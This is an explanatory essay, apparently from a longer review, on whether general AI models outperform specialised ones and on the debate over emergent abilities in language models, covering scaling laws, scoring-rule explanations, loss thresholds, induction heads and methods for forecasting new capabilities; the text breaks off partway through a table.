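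In 2026, biologists still use AlphaFold and similar networks to predict protein structures, and general language models have not replaced them. Ordinary text describes very few proteins atom by atom, so a model trained mainly on text has few examples to learn from. A general model can run AlphaFold as a tool, much as a biologist does, but the specialised network still makes the prediction. Drexler forecast roughly this arrangement in 2019.

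### Ng's objection

Even where a single model does well in many fields, its developers may have prepared it for each field separately. The computer scientist Andrew Ng makes a similar argument in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, a 2025 letter in the newsletter The Batch. He accepts that language models are much more general than programs that only play chess, because they learn from the public web, which covers so many subjects. But developers have now used nearly all of the open web, and he thinks further progress takes laborious work on one domain after another.

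If a model knows too little about some niche in healthcare, for example, researchers may have to find or generate a lot of text about it, remove the poor and repeated passages, and paraphrase the rest. If it can't use a web browser reliably, they may have to build many simulated websites where it can practise a narrow set of tasks. People read and practise far less and can still handle a wider range of tasks. Ng still expects this piecemeal work, with some help from the models' limited ability to generalise, to keep producing rapid improvement.

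Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI after eight months, has similar doubts. He thinks that language models generalise poorly and that existing data hardly covers most economically valuable skills. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*, he also thinks most work depends too much on context to turn into an exercise that a computer can grade. A contributor to the online discussion *I think I agree with this?* compares the use of experts to write training examples to "a large-scale reprise of the expert systems era". The builders of the expert system MYCIN also had to get knowledge from specialists, though they wrote it down as rules.

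Ng's argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of model that may look the same to a user. Suppose a company prepares data and practice environments for 1,000 jobs, one at a time, and trains one model on all of them. The result is a general-purpose system, but if the 1,001st job takes as much preparation as the first, the company has in effect put 1,000 specialists into one model. A model is general in a stronger sense if it can do reasonably well at a job nobody prepared it for, or if learning some jobs makes the next one easier to learn.

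Contest results can't easily distinguish general systems from specialised ones, because programming and mathematics are among the easiest fields to prepare a model for. Both have decades of past problems and fairly clear scoring. Companies also rarely publish their full training data, so outsiders can't tell how much a model was prepared. A better test would use a field that the developers had deliberately left out of training. Ficek and colleagues found that their training also helped on other programming contests, but they warn that their findings may not extend beyond competitive programming.

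Work on AI agents partly supports Ng. In *AutoFyn Technical Report*, Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues (2026) used the same framework for olympiad mathematics, data science and the search for security flaws. The models' parameters never changed, so the models were not trained separately for each field. But each field needed its own way of checking answers. In mathematics the system looked for counterexamples, in data science it used a benchmark's scoring program, and in security it ran the attack to see whether it worked.

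Developers can put all this preparation into a single model, so Ng's argument doesn't restore the old expectation that specialised systems will win. It casts more doubt on the idea that a model that does well at ten contests will do well at an eleventh kind of task. Ng also assumes that preparation will keep requiring a lot of human labour, which is already less true of programming. Ficek's group used an automated system to collect contest problems and package them with their tests, and a general model wrote more than a million worked solutions for training the smaller model.

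## Abilities absent in small models, and the dispute over how to measure them

The developers of a task-specific system choose the task and can follow the system's progress on it. The developers of a general-purpose model train it to lower one loss on all kinds of text, and they often find out only afterwards which tasks it can do. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out that developers can predict a large model's loss quite precisely before training it, but its performance on a particular task may change abruptly and without warning. Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about whether such changes are real or come from how people score the answers.

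### The scaling law for loss

The loss is predictable because it follows a scaling law, a formula that connects it with scale. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, give a common version for models of different sizes that train on the same amount of text:

loss(N) = E + (N₀ / N)ᵅ.

N is the number of parameters. E is the loss that would remain however large the model became, because the next word of a text isn't always predictable. Researchers choose E, N₀ and α to fit the losses of models they have already trained.

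With invented values of E = 1.5, N₀ = 1 billion and α = 0.3, the formula gives these losses:

| Parameters | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.50 |
| 10 billion | 2.00 |
| 100 billion | 1.75 |
| 1 trillion | 1.63 |

Each tenfold increase in size halves the part of the loss above 1.5, so the gains shrink predictably. Similar formulas hold for the amount of training data and computation. Ganguli's group, at the AI company Anthropic, compares the three to ingredients in a chemical reaction, because a shortage of one limits the gains from the others. A company can fit the formula to cheap models and use it to estimate the loss of an expensive one, which makes the investment less risky.

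The loss is an average over all kinds of text, though, so a single task hardly affects it. Suppose one word in a million is the answer to a sum. If a larger model's loss on those words is lower by 2, that reduces its average loss by only 0.000002. The model may have learned to add, but nobody could tell from the average. Ganguli and colleagues compare the problem to forecasting the weather, which is harder for a single day than for a whole season.

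### Sudden improvements on particular tasks

GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit addition problems right. The model with 13 billion parameters got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. The small models' results gave little reason to expect such an improvement.

Gopher, a DeepMind language model, showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. Random guessing gives 25%. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, while the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%.

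More examples came from BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks that 450 researchers put together to test language models. One task is to turn phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, so that "ðə kæt sæt" becomes "the cat sat". GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA did very badly at this until they reached roughly 13 billion and 68 billion parameters respectively, and then improved sharply. But performance on most BIG-bench tasks improved smoothly with size, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*.

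### Absence and unpredictability

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of these cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and add that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

Whether small models lack an ability is a separate question from whether performance at larger sizes can be predicted. Water doesn't boil at 90 °C and does at 100 °C, but anyone who knows the boiling point can predict when it will start. Similarly, an ability could be absent from small models and still appear at a predictable size. An ability could also be present in models of every size but improve so erratically that nobody could predict the next model's score.

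The claim that small models lack certain abilities is weaker than it sounds, because a model only has to do clearly better than guessing to count as having an ability. Wei's group lists three-digit addition as emerging in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters, though the model still got 92% of the sums wrong at that size.

The size at which an ability appears also depends on how developers train the model. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, the largest versions of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and LaMDA (137 billion) did no better than chance. Google's PaLM did better than chance with 62 billion, perhaps because its training data was better. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that any ability requires a specific scale.

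"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also counts a technique as emergent if it helps only large models. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering a maths problem improved results only at around 100 billion parameters. Instruction tuning at first made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only at about 68 billion. Soon afterwards, another group used it successfully on a model with 11 billion parameters and a different design.

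### How exact-match scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from the scoring rule. The paper won an award at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference.

Their argument starts from the loss on a single token, −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Rearranging this gives

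p = e^(−loss).

If the loss falls smoothly as models grow, p rises smoothly too. Now suppose that a correct answer is L tokens long and that the researcher uses exact match, which gives credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and a mistake on one token makes a mistake on another neither more nor less likely, the probability of getting the whole answer right is

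p × p × … × p = p^L.

The table assumes an answer of five tokens. Its last column is the average number of wrong tokens, 5 × (1 − p).

| Probability per token, p | Loss per token | Whole answer right, p⁵ | Wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.03% | 4 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 33% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 77% | 0.25 |

Between the first two rows, the model more than doubles its accuracy on each token, but its exact-match score stays close to zero. Between the second and third rows, a gain of the same size raises the score by 30 points. A graph of the exact-match scores looks flat and then rises sharply, while the number of wrong tokens falls steadily.

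GPT-3's results on addition look less dramatic when converted to accuracy per digit. For a three-digit answer, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to getting each digit right about 22%, 43% and 93% of the time. The tenfold improvement from 8% to 80% becomes roughly a doubling. The conversion is rough because many of the sums have four digits and a GPT-3 token can contain several digits.

Researchers may also record an ability as absent because the test is too small to detect it. A model that gets 0.03% of answers right will most likely score zero on a test of 1,000 questions. Large gaps between model sizes can make improvement look more sudden than it is. GPT-3 went from 13 billion parameters straight to 175 billion, and models of intermediate size might have shown a gradual rise.

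The weakest part of the derivation is the assumption that tokens are independent, which Schaeffer's group admits in a footnote "is not true". When a model adds numbers, for example, one forgotten carry can make several digits wrong. If mistakes always occurred together, a model with a per-token accuracy of p = 0.5 would get half of its five-token answers right instead of 3%, and the exact-match score would rise as smoothly as p. The scoring rule can therefore produce a strong jump only if mistakes are spread across different answers, which researchers have to check for each task.

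The argument also depends on p rising smoothly on the particular task. The scaling law doesn't guarantee this, because it describes average loss across all text.

Wei's group had already noticed part of the effect. They found that the loss on correct answers to six BIG-bench tasks fell as small models grew, even while the models' scores stayed near chance. They warned that exact-match scoring could make gradual progress look sudden, but thought this was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on tasks where a model only has to choose an option.

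Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scoring is abrupt too. If a model gives the right option a probability of 0.30 and a wrong one 0.32, it gets no credit. A slightly better model might reverse these figures and get full credit. This argument is less convincing than the one about long answers. A test has many questions, and unless they are all about equally hard, models should start to get them right at different sizes. The average score should then rise gradually even though the score on each question doesn't.

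### Tests on GPT-3, BIG-bench and image networks

Schaeffer's group tested the explanation on the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to the public, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Under exact match, performance on the longer answers rose suddenly with size. The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. By this measure, the models improved steadily with size.

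They also generated more test problems, and on these larger tests even the smallest model did better than chance under exact match. Accuracy fell by roughly a constant factor with each extra digit, as p^L implies, so the independence assumption seems to be a reasonable approximation for these two tasks. The results are good evidence that small GPT-3 models had some ability that the earlier scores did not show. They are weaker evidence of smooth improvement, because there were only four models and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next.

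For BIG-bench, the researchers mostly had to rely on published scores. They used a formula that divides the total change in a model family's score by the size of a typical step from one model to the next. Scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 44 give 43, while five scores rising evenly from 1 to 44 give 4. High values appeared under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 measures. Exact match and multiple-choice grading accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities in a list Wei had compiled by hand. That figure would mean less if most BIG-bench tasks used those two measures anyway.

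LaMDA's outputs were available, so "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" could rescore them on multiple-choice tasks where the model had seemed to improve suddenly. The sudden improvements disappeared when the paper used the Brier score. This score adds up the squared differences between the probability the model gave each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so a lower score is better.

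The last test instead created jumps where nobody had reported any. The group trained small networks to compress photographs and reconstruct them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the number of photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff rose sharply. Networks that recognised handwritten characters also seemed to improve suddenly when they got credit only for classifying several characters in a row correctly. These experiments show that a scoring rule can produce a jump, but they don't show that scoring rules produced the jumps in language models.

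Schaeffer and colleagues add that BIG-bench offers many chances to find a jump. At least 220 tasks, about 40 measures and about 10 model families make roughly 88,000 combinations, and some will show a jump by luck. Random differences between training runs, such as the seed, can also affect the scores.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reaches a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. It argues that some reported emergent abilities seem to be mirages, and explicitly does not claim that language models cannot have such abilities.

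Schaeffer went a little further when he told Stanford HAI, his university's institute for human-centred AI, that there was no evidence of a whole greater than the sum of its parts. Many physicists would disagree because they use the word "emergent" differently. In *Emergence*, a physicist's review, McKenzie (2025) defines an emergent property as one that a system has and its parts lack, such as the wetness of water, which no single molecule has. He says nobody has established whether sudden change or unpredictability is necessary or sufficient for this kind of novelty. By his definition, GPT-3's ability to add is emergent even if it improved smoothly, since none of the model's 175 billion parameters can add.

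### When only the whole answer matters

Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper, replied that for abilities like arithmetic, only the right answer matters. As Quanta Magazine points out, 376 is closer to the sum of 100 and 278 than −9.34 is, but neither answer could be used on an invoice. If a model is useless at one size and useful at the next, the change matters to its users, even if its accuracy on each token improved smoothly.

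This reply is strong for tasks with many steps. If a model gets each of 50 steps right 90% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes, it finishes the task 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes 61% of the time. Someone who measured only completed tasks would see a system that almost always fails become one that succeeds more often than not. The same could happen with a dangerous task, so the calculation by Schaeffer and his colleagues is also a reason to measure each step separately.

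But the reply supports only the part of the original claim that small models lack a useful ability, not the part that nobody could have predicted the ability. It is also hard to reconcile with a list that counts three-digit addition as present when 92% of the answers are wrong.

Wei's *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* gives other reasons for taking these abilities seriously. One is that developers don't explicitly train for them, but that is a different sense of "emergent" from being absent in small models.

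Tianshi Li of Northeastern University told Quanta Magazine that the abilities are still unpredictable in one sense, because Schaeffer's group doesn't explain how to tell which measures will show a sudden improvement, or when. The formula p^L partly addresses this, since it implies that long answers scored by exact match will tend to improve late and steeply. But a forecaster would need to know how p changes on a given task to predict when the improvement will come. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic agreed that dividing a task into steps was useful but thought it didn't explain every jump, because some remain with single-step tasks or continuous measures.

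### Thresholds in the loss

The best evidence for Tamkin's view comes from the 2024 work by Du's group at the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. They trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on twelve benchmarks, often at many points during training, and compared the scores with each model's loss instead of its size.

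Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. A small model can also reach a low loss by training on more or better text. This helps explain why PaLM with 62 billion parameters could do things that GPT-3 with 175 billion could not.

On eight of the benchmarks, including reading comprehension and factual questions, scores improved from the start of training. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, which corresponds to a typical probability of 11% for the correct next token, and then began to rise. These four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exam questions, a set of mathematical word problems, and a Chinese translation of those problems.

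Du and colleagues then tested Schaeffer's explanation by scoring the two sets of exam questions with continuous measures. The probability the models gave to the right option showed the same threshold as their accuracy. The Brier score improved somewhat before the threshold, but they argue that this wasn't progress on the task.

Suppose a model knows nothing about a set of four-option questions but always assigns a probability of 0.7 to one option and 0.1 to each of the others. It is right a quarter of the time, and its Brier score averages 1.02. If it learns to assign 0.25 to every option, its score improves to 0.75, although it still knows nothing. Before the loss reached 2.2, the models never scored below 0.75. The smooth Brier curves for LaMDA may therefore reflect, at least in part, a model becoming less overconfident rather than gradually gaining knowledge.

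Du's results are stronger evidence that abilities can be absent at first than that they appear suddenly. Scores stayed flat until the loss fell below 2.2, then climbed gradually rather than leaping between two model sizes. Even so, a forecaster who had seen only the flat part of the graphs would not know that a rise was coming.

Du's group proposes a new definition on this basis, by which an ability is emergent if models with a higher pretraining loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. Combined with the scaling law, a threshold η in the loss gives a threshold in size:

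N = N₀ × (η − E)^(−1/α).

With the invented values used earlier and η = 2.2, this is 1 billion × 0.7^(−3.33), or about 3.3 billion parameters. Smaller models trained on the same amount of text would score no better than guessing. The older, size-based definition is then a special case of the new one.

The loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to Du's models, because a different mixture of text or a different way of dividing it into tokens would change the loss. The four benchmarks that share this threshold amount to two kinds of test in two languages, so the overlap is less surprising than it first seems.

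Du's group thinks that scores on the exam questions and mathematical problems stay flat at first simply because those tasks are harder. The multiple-choice format might explain some of the flat stretch on the exam questions, since a model could have learned a fact but fail to match it with the right letter. But one of the reading tests has a similar format, and scores on it improved from the start.

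### Whether the abilities are all in-context learning

Lu and colleagues doubt the long list of emergent abilities for another reason. They tested GPT-3 and several other model families with and without examples in the prompt, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025). Without examples, the models performed close to chance on complex tasks. Lu's group argues that the dozens of apparently separate abilities are mostly one, the ability to use examples in a prompt.

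If this is right, large models are less mysterious than the list suggests. It would also be reassuring about safety, because a model would be unlikely to start doing something complex without a user showing it how.

But in-context learning itself improves with scale, as the GPT-3 models' results on LAMBADA showed. So Lu's view may reduce many emergent abilities to one, in-context learning, that is still emergent. And if the examples in a prompt only show which pretrained abilities the user wants, the model still had to acquire those abilities somehow.

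Berti and colleagues warn that Lu's results may not hold for newer models, and they note that the study used the all-or-nothing scoring that Schaeffer's group criticised. One reason for doubt is that general models solved mathematical olympiad problems in 2025. These problems are much harder than the tasks on Wei's list and don't come with worked examples. But developers had trained these models further on reasoning and following instructions, so their success doesn't show what pretraining alone produces.

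### Whether a benchmark score shows an ability

Berti and colleagues' survey found no agreed definition of an emergent ability, although most researchers use the one from 2022. According to the survey, Schaeffer's explanation works for some tasks but not all. For example, the phonetic spelling task from BIG-bench still shows a jump under continuous scoring. The survey also notes that Du's evidence is correlational and comes from models that differ in size by a factor of only about 100.

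The evidence so far suggests that scoring rules account for most of the apparent suddenness in arithmetic, the most prominent example. They don't explain the flat stretches that Du's group found. The claim that small models can lack an ability has therefore held up better than the claim that abilities appear suddenly.

The two sides disagree about how to score a test, but both assume that it measures an ability. Kearns (2025) questions this assumption in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis that appeared online in February 2026. Construct validity is a term from psychology for whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. A set of arithmetic problems has construct validity only if the scores depend on skill at arithmetic.

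Benchmarks can fall short in many ways. A model's training data may have included the questions, or the answer key may contain mistakes. Kearns also cites research in which rewording questions or changing the names in arithmetic problems altered scores considerably. If a model can solve a problem about Anna's apples but not the same problem about Piotr's, its score partly measures something other than arithmetic.

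One solution is to look for abilities behind the results of many tests. Psychologists do this by finding groups of tests on which the same people do well. When researchers applied the method to language models, one factor dominated the results, and Kearns argues that it largely reflected model size. Similarly, among schoolchildren of different ages, those with bigger feet read better, but only because they are older.

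Computer scientists have tried to predict benchmark scores from model size with scaling laws, but their method treats every score as accurate. Kearns combines it with an approach that allows for error but ignores size. In the resulting statistical model, size influences a few underlying abilities, which in turn influence the scores, with some random error. On results from a public leaderboard for language models, this removed the dominant factor. The model also predicted scores on tasks left out of the analysis better than scaling laws did.

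This approach could improve the debate about emergence by letting researchers ask whether an underlying ability changes suddenly, instead of arguing over one score at a time. Kearns hopes that errors in individual benchmarks will largely cancel out across many of them. That is reasonable for random mistakes in answer keys, but not for faults that push many scores in the same direction. If a model's training data contains the questions from most of the mathematics benchmarks, its average score will still overstate its mathematical ability.

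## Why an ability appears when it does, and whether that can be predicted

Arguments about scoring concern only a model's test performance. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that a jump in scores, however measured, is not enough to establish emergence. They reserve the word for cases in which the network has also reorganised internally, so that a new and simpler description explains how it does the task. Checking this requires looking inside the network, and several groups have tried to find out what changes there when an ability appears.

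### A stricter meaning of "emergent"

This standard comes from complexity science, which studies how large-scale behaviour arises from many interacting parts. Predicting a river's flow molecule by molecule would require every molecule's position and momentum. Engineers instead use fluid dynamics, which needs only a few quantities, such as pressure and total mass. Krakauer and colleagues count the flow as emergent because this simpler description works, whether or not it began to work suddenly. For a language model's arithmetic, the equivalent would be a short description of the model's method that predicts its answers without mentioning individual parameters.

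They list five conditions and say that the word typically applies when at least some of them hold:

- Scaling: adding more parts of the same kind produces a new organisation with a simpler description.
- Criticality: the system changes rapidly, as water does when it freezes, and the new state has its own description.
- Compression: the system forms a compact internal representation and uses it to work more accurately or efficiently.
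- Novel bases: the system finds a small "alphabet" of building blocks that can encode many regularities.
- Generalisation: abilities that arise from one task also work on different ones.

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of system. In a "knowledge-out" system, simple parts following simple rules produce complex behaviour. Quartz, for example, generates a voltage under pressure. Language models are "knowledge-in" systems, because training adjusts every parameter to absorb structure from a huge amount of text. Complex behaviour is weaker evidence of emergence there, since much of the complexity was already in the text. A sudden improvement is weak evidence too. A program may do nothing useful until the programmer adds the last loop and then work perfectly, but nobody would call the result emergent.

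One possible example of emergence is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. It formed an internal representation of the board, which looks like compression. Krakauer and colleagues hesitate to call this emergent, because another study found that the representation was more like a large collection of rules of thumb, and because they see only weak evidence that the network relies on the representation.

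The philosopher Vladimír Havlík takes the opposite view in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025). He argues that these abilities are already emergent in much the same sense as McKenzie's, because they belong to the whole network and not to single neurons. This use of the word is reasonable, but it covers almost everything a large network does. The stricter definition is more useful for explaining why an ability appears, because researchers can use it to decide what to look for.

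Even if some abilities count as emergent, Krakauer and colleagues would not say that language models have "emergent intelligence". They think intelligence means solving a wide range of problems with a few compact ideas and adapting those ideas by analogy. Physicists, for instance, use the same inverse-square law for gravity, electric charge and sound. A calculator is far better than people at arithmetic, but it cannot turn its methods into new ones. Krakauer and colleagues think that language models, which have an enormous number of parameters and use a lot of energy, have so far shown only capability like the calculator's.

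Their point about efficiency seems right, but it matters less in practice, because a model that solves many different kinds of problems inefficiently may be as useful, or as dangerous, as one that solves them efficiently. GPT-3 could also perform some new tasks from a short prompt, which is at least a limited form of the flexibility they have in mind.

### Training the same model many times

Training a large model is expensive, so researchers usually train only one at each size. This means they cannot tell how much a result depends on the random seed, which sets things like the starting parameters and the order of the training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers of several sizes to add numbers, with 200 at each size that differed only in their seed. The training problems had numbers of up to 35 digits and the test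 problems had 40, so a network had to learn a method that also worked on longer numbers.

At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one with high accuracy and one with low. An average can hide this completely. Suppose that a failed network scores 2% and a successful one 90%, and that researchers train ten networks at each of four sizes:

| Size | Networks that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
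|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 1 of 10 | 11% | 2% |
| Second | 4 of 10 | 37% | 2% |
| Third | 6 of 10 | 55% | 90% |
| Largest | 9 of 10 | 81% | 90% |

The average rises fairly steadily because the chance of success grows gradually with size, but no network scores anywhere near 37% or 55%. Someone who trained only one network of each size might well get scores of 2%, 2%, 90% and 90% and report a sudden jump at the third size. With other seeds, the jump would come earlier or later.

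Zhao's real results followed this pattern except below a certain minimum size, where no network learned to handle the longer numbers. Successful networks appeared abruptly at three layers, and above the minimum size, success became gradually more likely. The results support the claim that very small models can lack an ability altogether, but they also suggest that the size at which a single series of models improves depends partly on luck.

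Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer, which changes smoothly as the predictions improve. The networks still formed two groups, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create the split.

Repeating this with a large language model would cost too much, so the group instead took Qwen2.5 models that Alibaba had already pretrained, replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random values, and trained them further on mixtures of news and MMLU exam questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When exam questions made up 10% of the text, some copies of the model with 0.5 billion parameters scored close to 0%, and others scored 25% or more. All the copies of a model three times as large scored around 25% or better.

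This experiment is weaker evidence about knowledge. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the copies near 0% had not learned to answer with one of the options. The seed mainly affected whether a copy learned this format. The copies also shared most of their pretrained parameters, so they varied less than models trained from scratch would.

In a third experiment, on grammar, the group trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fitted two rules, one based on sentence structure and one based only on word order. The rules produce different questions from a sentence like "The unicorn that can fly does sleep". The structural rule correctly moves "does" to the front, while the word-order rule moves "can" because it is the first auxiliary verb. Networks with three layers mostly scored around 70%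 on sentences of this kind. Networks with six layers applied one rule more consistently. With most random seeds they scored 100%, but with some they scored 0% because they had learned the word-order rule.

### How a network continues a repeated pattern

These experiments show that some networks learn a method and others don't, but not what the method is. The best-understood method is the one networks use to continue a repeated pattern, and it depends on attention.

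Attention is how a transformer moves information between tokens. Each layer contains several attention heads. For every token, a head calculates three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the head multiplies that token's query by the key of each available token, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score. If the scores are s₁, s₂ and so on, the weight on token j is

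wⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …).

The weights add up to 1. Scores of 3, 0 and 0, for example, give weights of about 0.91, 0.05 and 0.05. The head outputs the weighted average of the tokens' values, so here it mostly copies information from the first token. Training adjusts the parameters that produce the queries, keys and values, and so determines which tokens each head draws on.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a circuit of two heads that continues repeated patterns. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and now reaches the word "Mrs" again. Treating each word as one token, the circuit works as follows:

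1. In an early layer, a previous-token head gives most of its weight to the token just before each token. This adds to "Dursley" the information that "Mrs" came before it.
2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "Mrs" looks for tokens that followed an earlier "Mrs". It gives a high weight to "Dursley" and makes that the more likely next word.

The same two steps work for any pair of tokens, including random ones the model has never seen together, so the circuit is a general method rather than a list of memorised phrases. It normally needs at least two layers, because the induction head uses information that the previous-token head has already moved.

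Olsson's group, at Anthropic, studied 34 transformers during training. They measured how much better each one predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, since a model that uses its context well should benefit from having more of it. In networks with more than one layer, this advantage rose abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, in the same period that induction heads formed. The difference in loss grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, which means that the probability of the correct token was typically about 1.5 times as high at the later position.

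The models' mistakes changed as one would expect from the circuit. On the opening of a Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Two changes that happen together may have a common cause, so the group also altered the attention heads to let a single layer use information about the previous token. One-layer networks, which had lacked the ability, then developed it, and deeper networks developed it earlier in training. Removing the induction heads from small trained networks greatly reduced the benefit of context, but the group had only correlational evidence for large models.

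Later work partly fills this gap. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing induction heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their performance on artificial sequences to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse without them but stayed above chance. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds that induction heads are distinct from, but correlated with, function-vector heads, which carry information about the task that the examples in a prompt illustrate. Induction therefore probably does not fully explain how models like GPT-3 use examples.

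Induction still meets Krakauer's standard better than most jumps in benchmark scores do. A one-sentence rule predicts what the circuit does without reference to its parameters, the circuit forms rapidly, and it works on new material. But induction hardly counts as an ability of large models under the 2022 definition, because networks with only two layers have it.

Researchers have also begun to explain when induction appears. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the training time a simplified transformer needs grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time. In the experiments of *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), induction heads never formed when the context was 16 tokens or shorter, or when only 30% of the passages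 contained a repeated pair of tokens. These findings are compatible because a very short text rarely contains any repetition, while in a long one the relevant earlier token is harder to find.

### Sudden gains and attention patterns

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for similar changes behind other abilities. They studied five sizes of Pythia, a family of public language models with copies saved throughout training. The sizes ranged from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and each was trained with ten different random seeds.

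In one task, the prompt contained a string followed by the same string without its last token, and the model had to supply that token. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten random seeds succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. In the successful models, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two consecutive saved copies. These copies were 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000-step training run. Probability is a continuous measure, so exact-match scoring cannot explain the jump.

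Larger models also learned the task earlier on average, which suggests one reason an ability can seem to depend on a particular size. Researchers usually test a model only when training ends. If one model learns a task just before training ends and a slightly smaller one would have learned it just after, the smaller one will look incapable of it.

To find out what had changed inside the models, Baherwani's group compared the copies saved just before and just after a jump. They gave both the same prompt and transferred the later copy's attention weights into the earlier copy, one head at a time. Transferring the weights of the 16 most helpful heads together recovered most of the improvement. The earlier copy could therefore already do most of the other computation that prompt required, but it was attending to the wrong tokens.

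One task was to complete a sentence in which John gives something to Mary. When the model had to name the recipient, one attention head gave a lot of weight to "John" before the jump and most of its weight to "Mary" afterwards.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it mostly concerns single prompts. Different prompts for the same copying task produced jumps at different times. The sets of helpful heads for two such prompts overlapped by about 23% on average, compared with 5% for randomly chosen sets.

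An artificial task shows why learning where to look can take so long. The network reads 16 random bits and has to produce 16 more. Each new bit depends on three of the original bits and is 1 only if an odd number of those three are 1. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16. Finding two of the right three doesn't help, because the remaining bit is equally likely to change the answer or leave it alone, so the loss stays flat for a long time and drops sharply when a head finds the right combination.

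The task is harder when each answer depends on eight of the 16 bits, which allows 12,870 combinations. A network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but when the researchers nudged its attention towards the correct bits, it learned the task in under 1,000. Networks with more heads also did better, perhaps because each head searches separately, but adding layers did not help and often made performance worse.

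### Using fine-tuning to look ahead

Explaining past jumps in ability doesn't necessarily make the next one predictable. Prediction is hardest when every existing model still scores no better than chance. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) addressed this by fine-tuning existing models on the task. They found that fine-tuned models begin to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss than prompted ones, so the ability can be detected in weaker models. With more fine-tuning examples, it appeared at an even higher loss.

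They describe a model's accuracy as

accuracy = B + A × max(E − loss, 0).

B is the accuracy from guessing, E is the loss at which improvement starts, and A is how quickly accuracy then rises. E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D, according to

E(D) = k × (log D)ᵅ + C,

where the researchers choose k, α and C to fit the results. Suppose that an ability appears at a loss of 2.2 with 10,000 examples, 2.1 with 1,000 and 2.0 with 100. Each tenfold cut in the examples lowers E by 0.1. With ten examples, about as many as fit in a few-shot prompt, the ability should therefore appear at 1.9, and a scaling law can convert this into the size of a future model.

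Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They made predictions from copies of the 3-billion-parameter model, which performed at or near chance, and checked them against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. The table gives the largest successful lead on each benchmark. The lead is the computation used to train the earliest model with the ability, divided by the computation used to train the best model used for the prediction.

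| Benchmark | What it tests | Lead in computation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | Mathematical word problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

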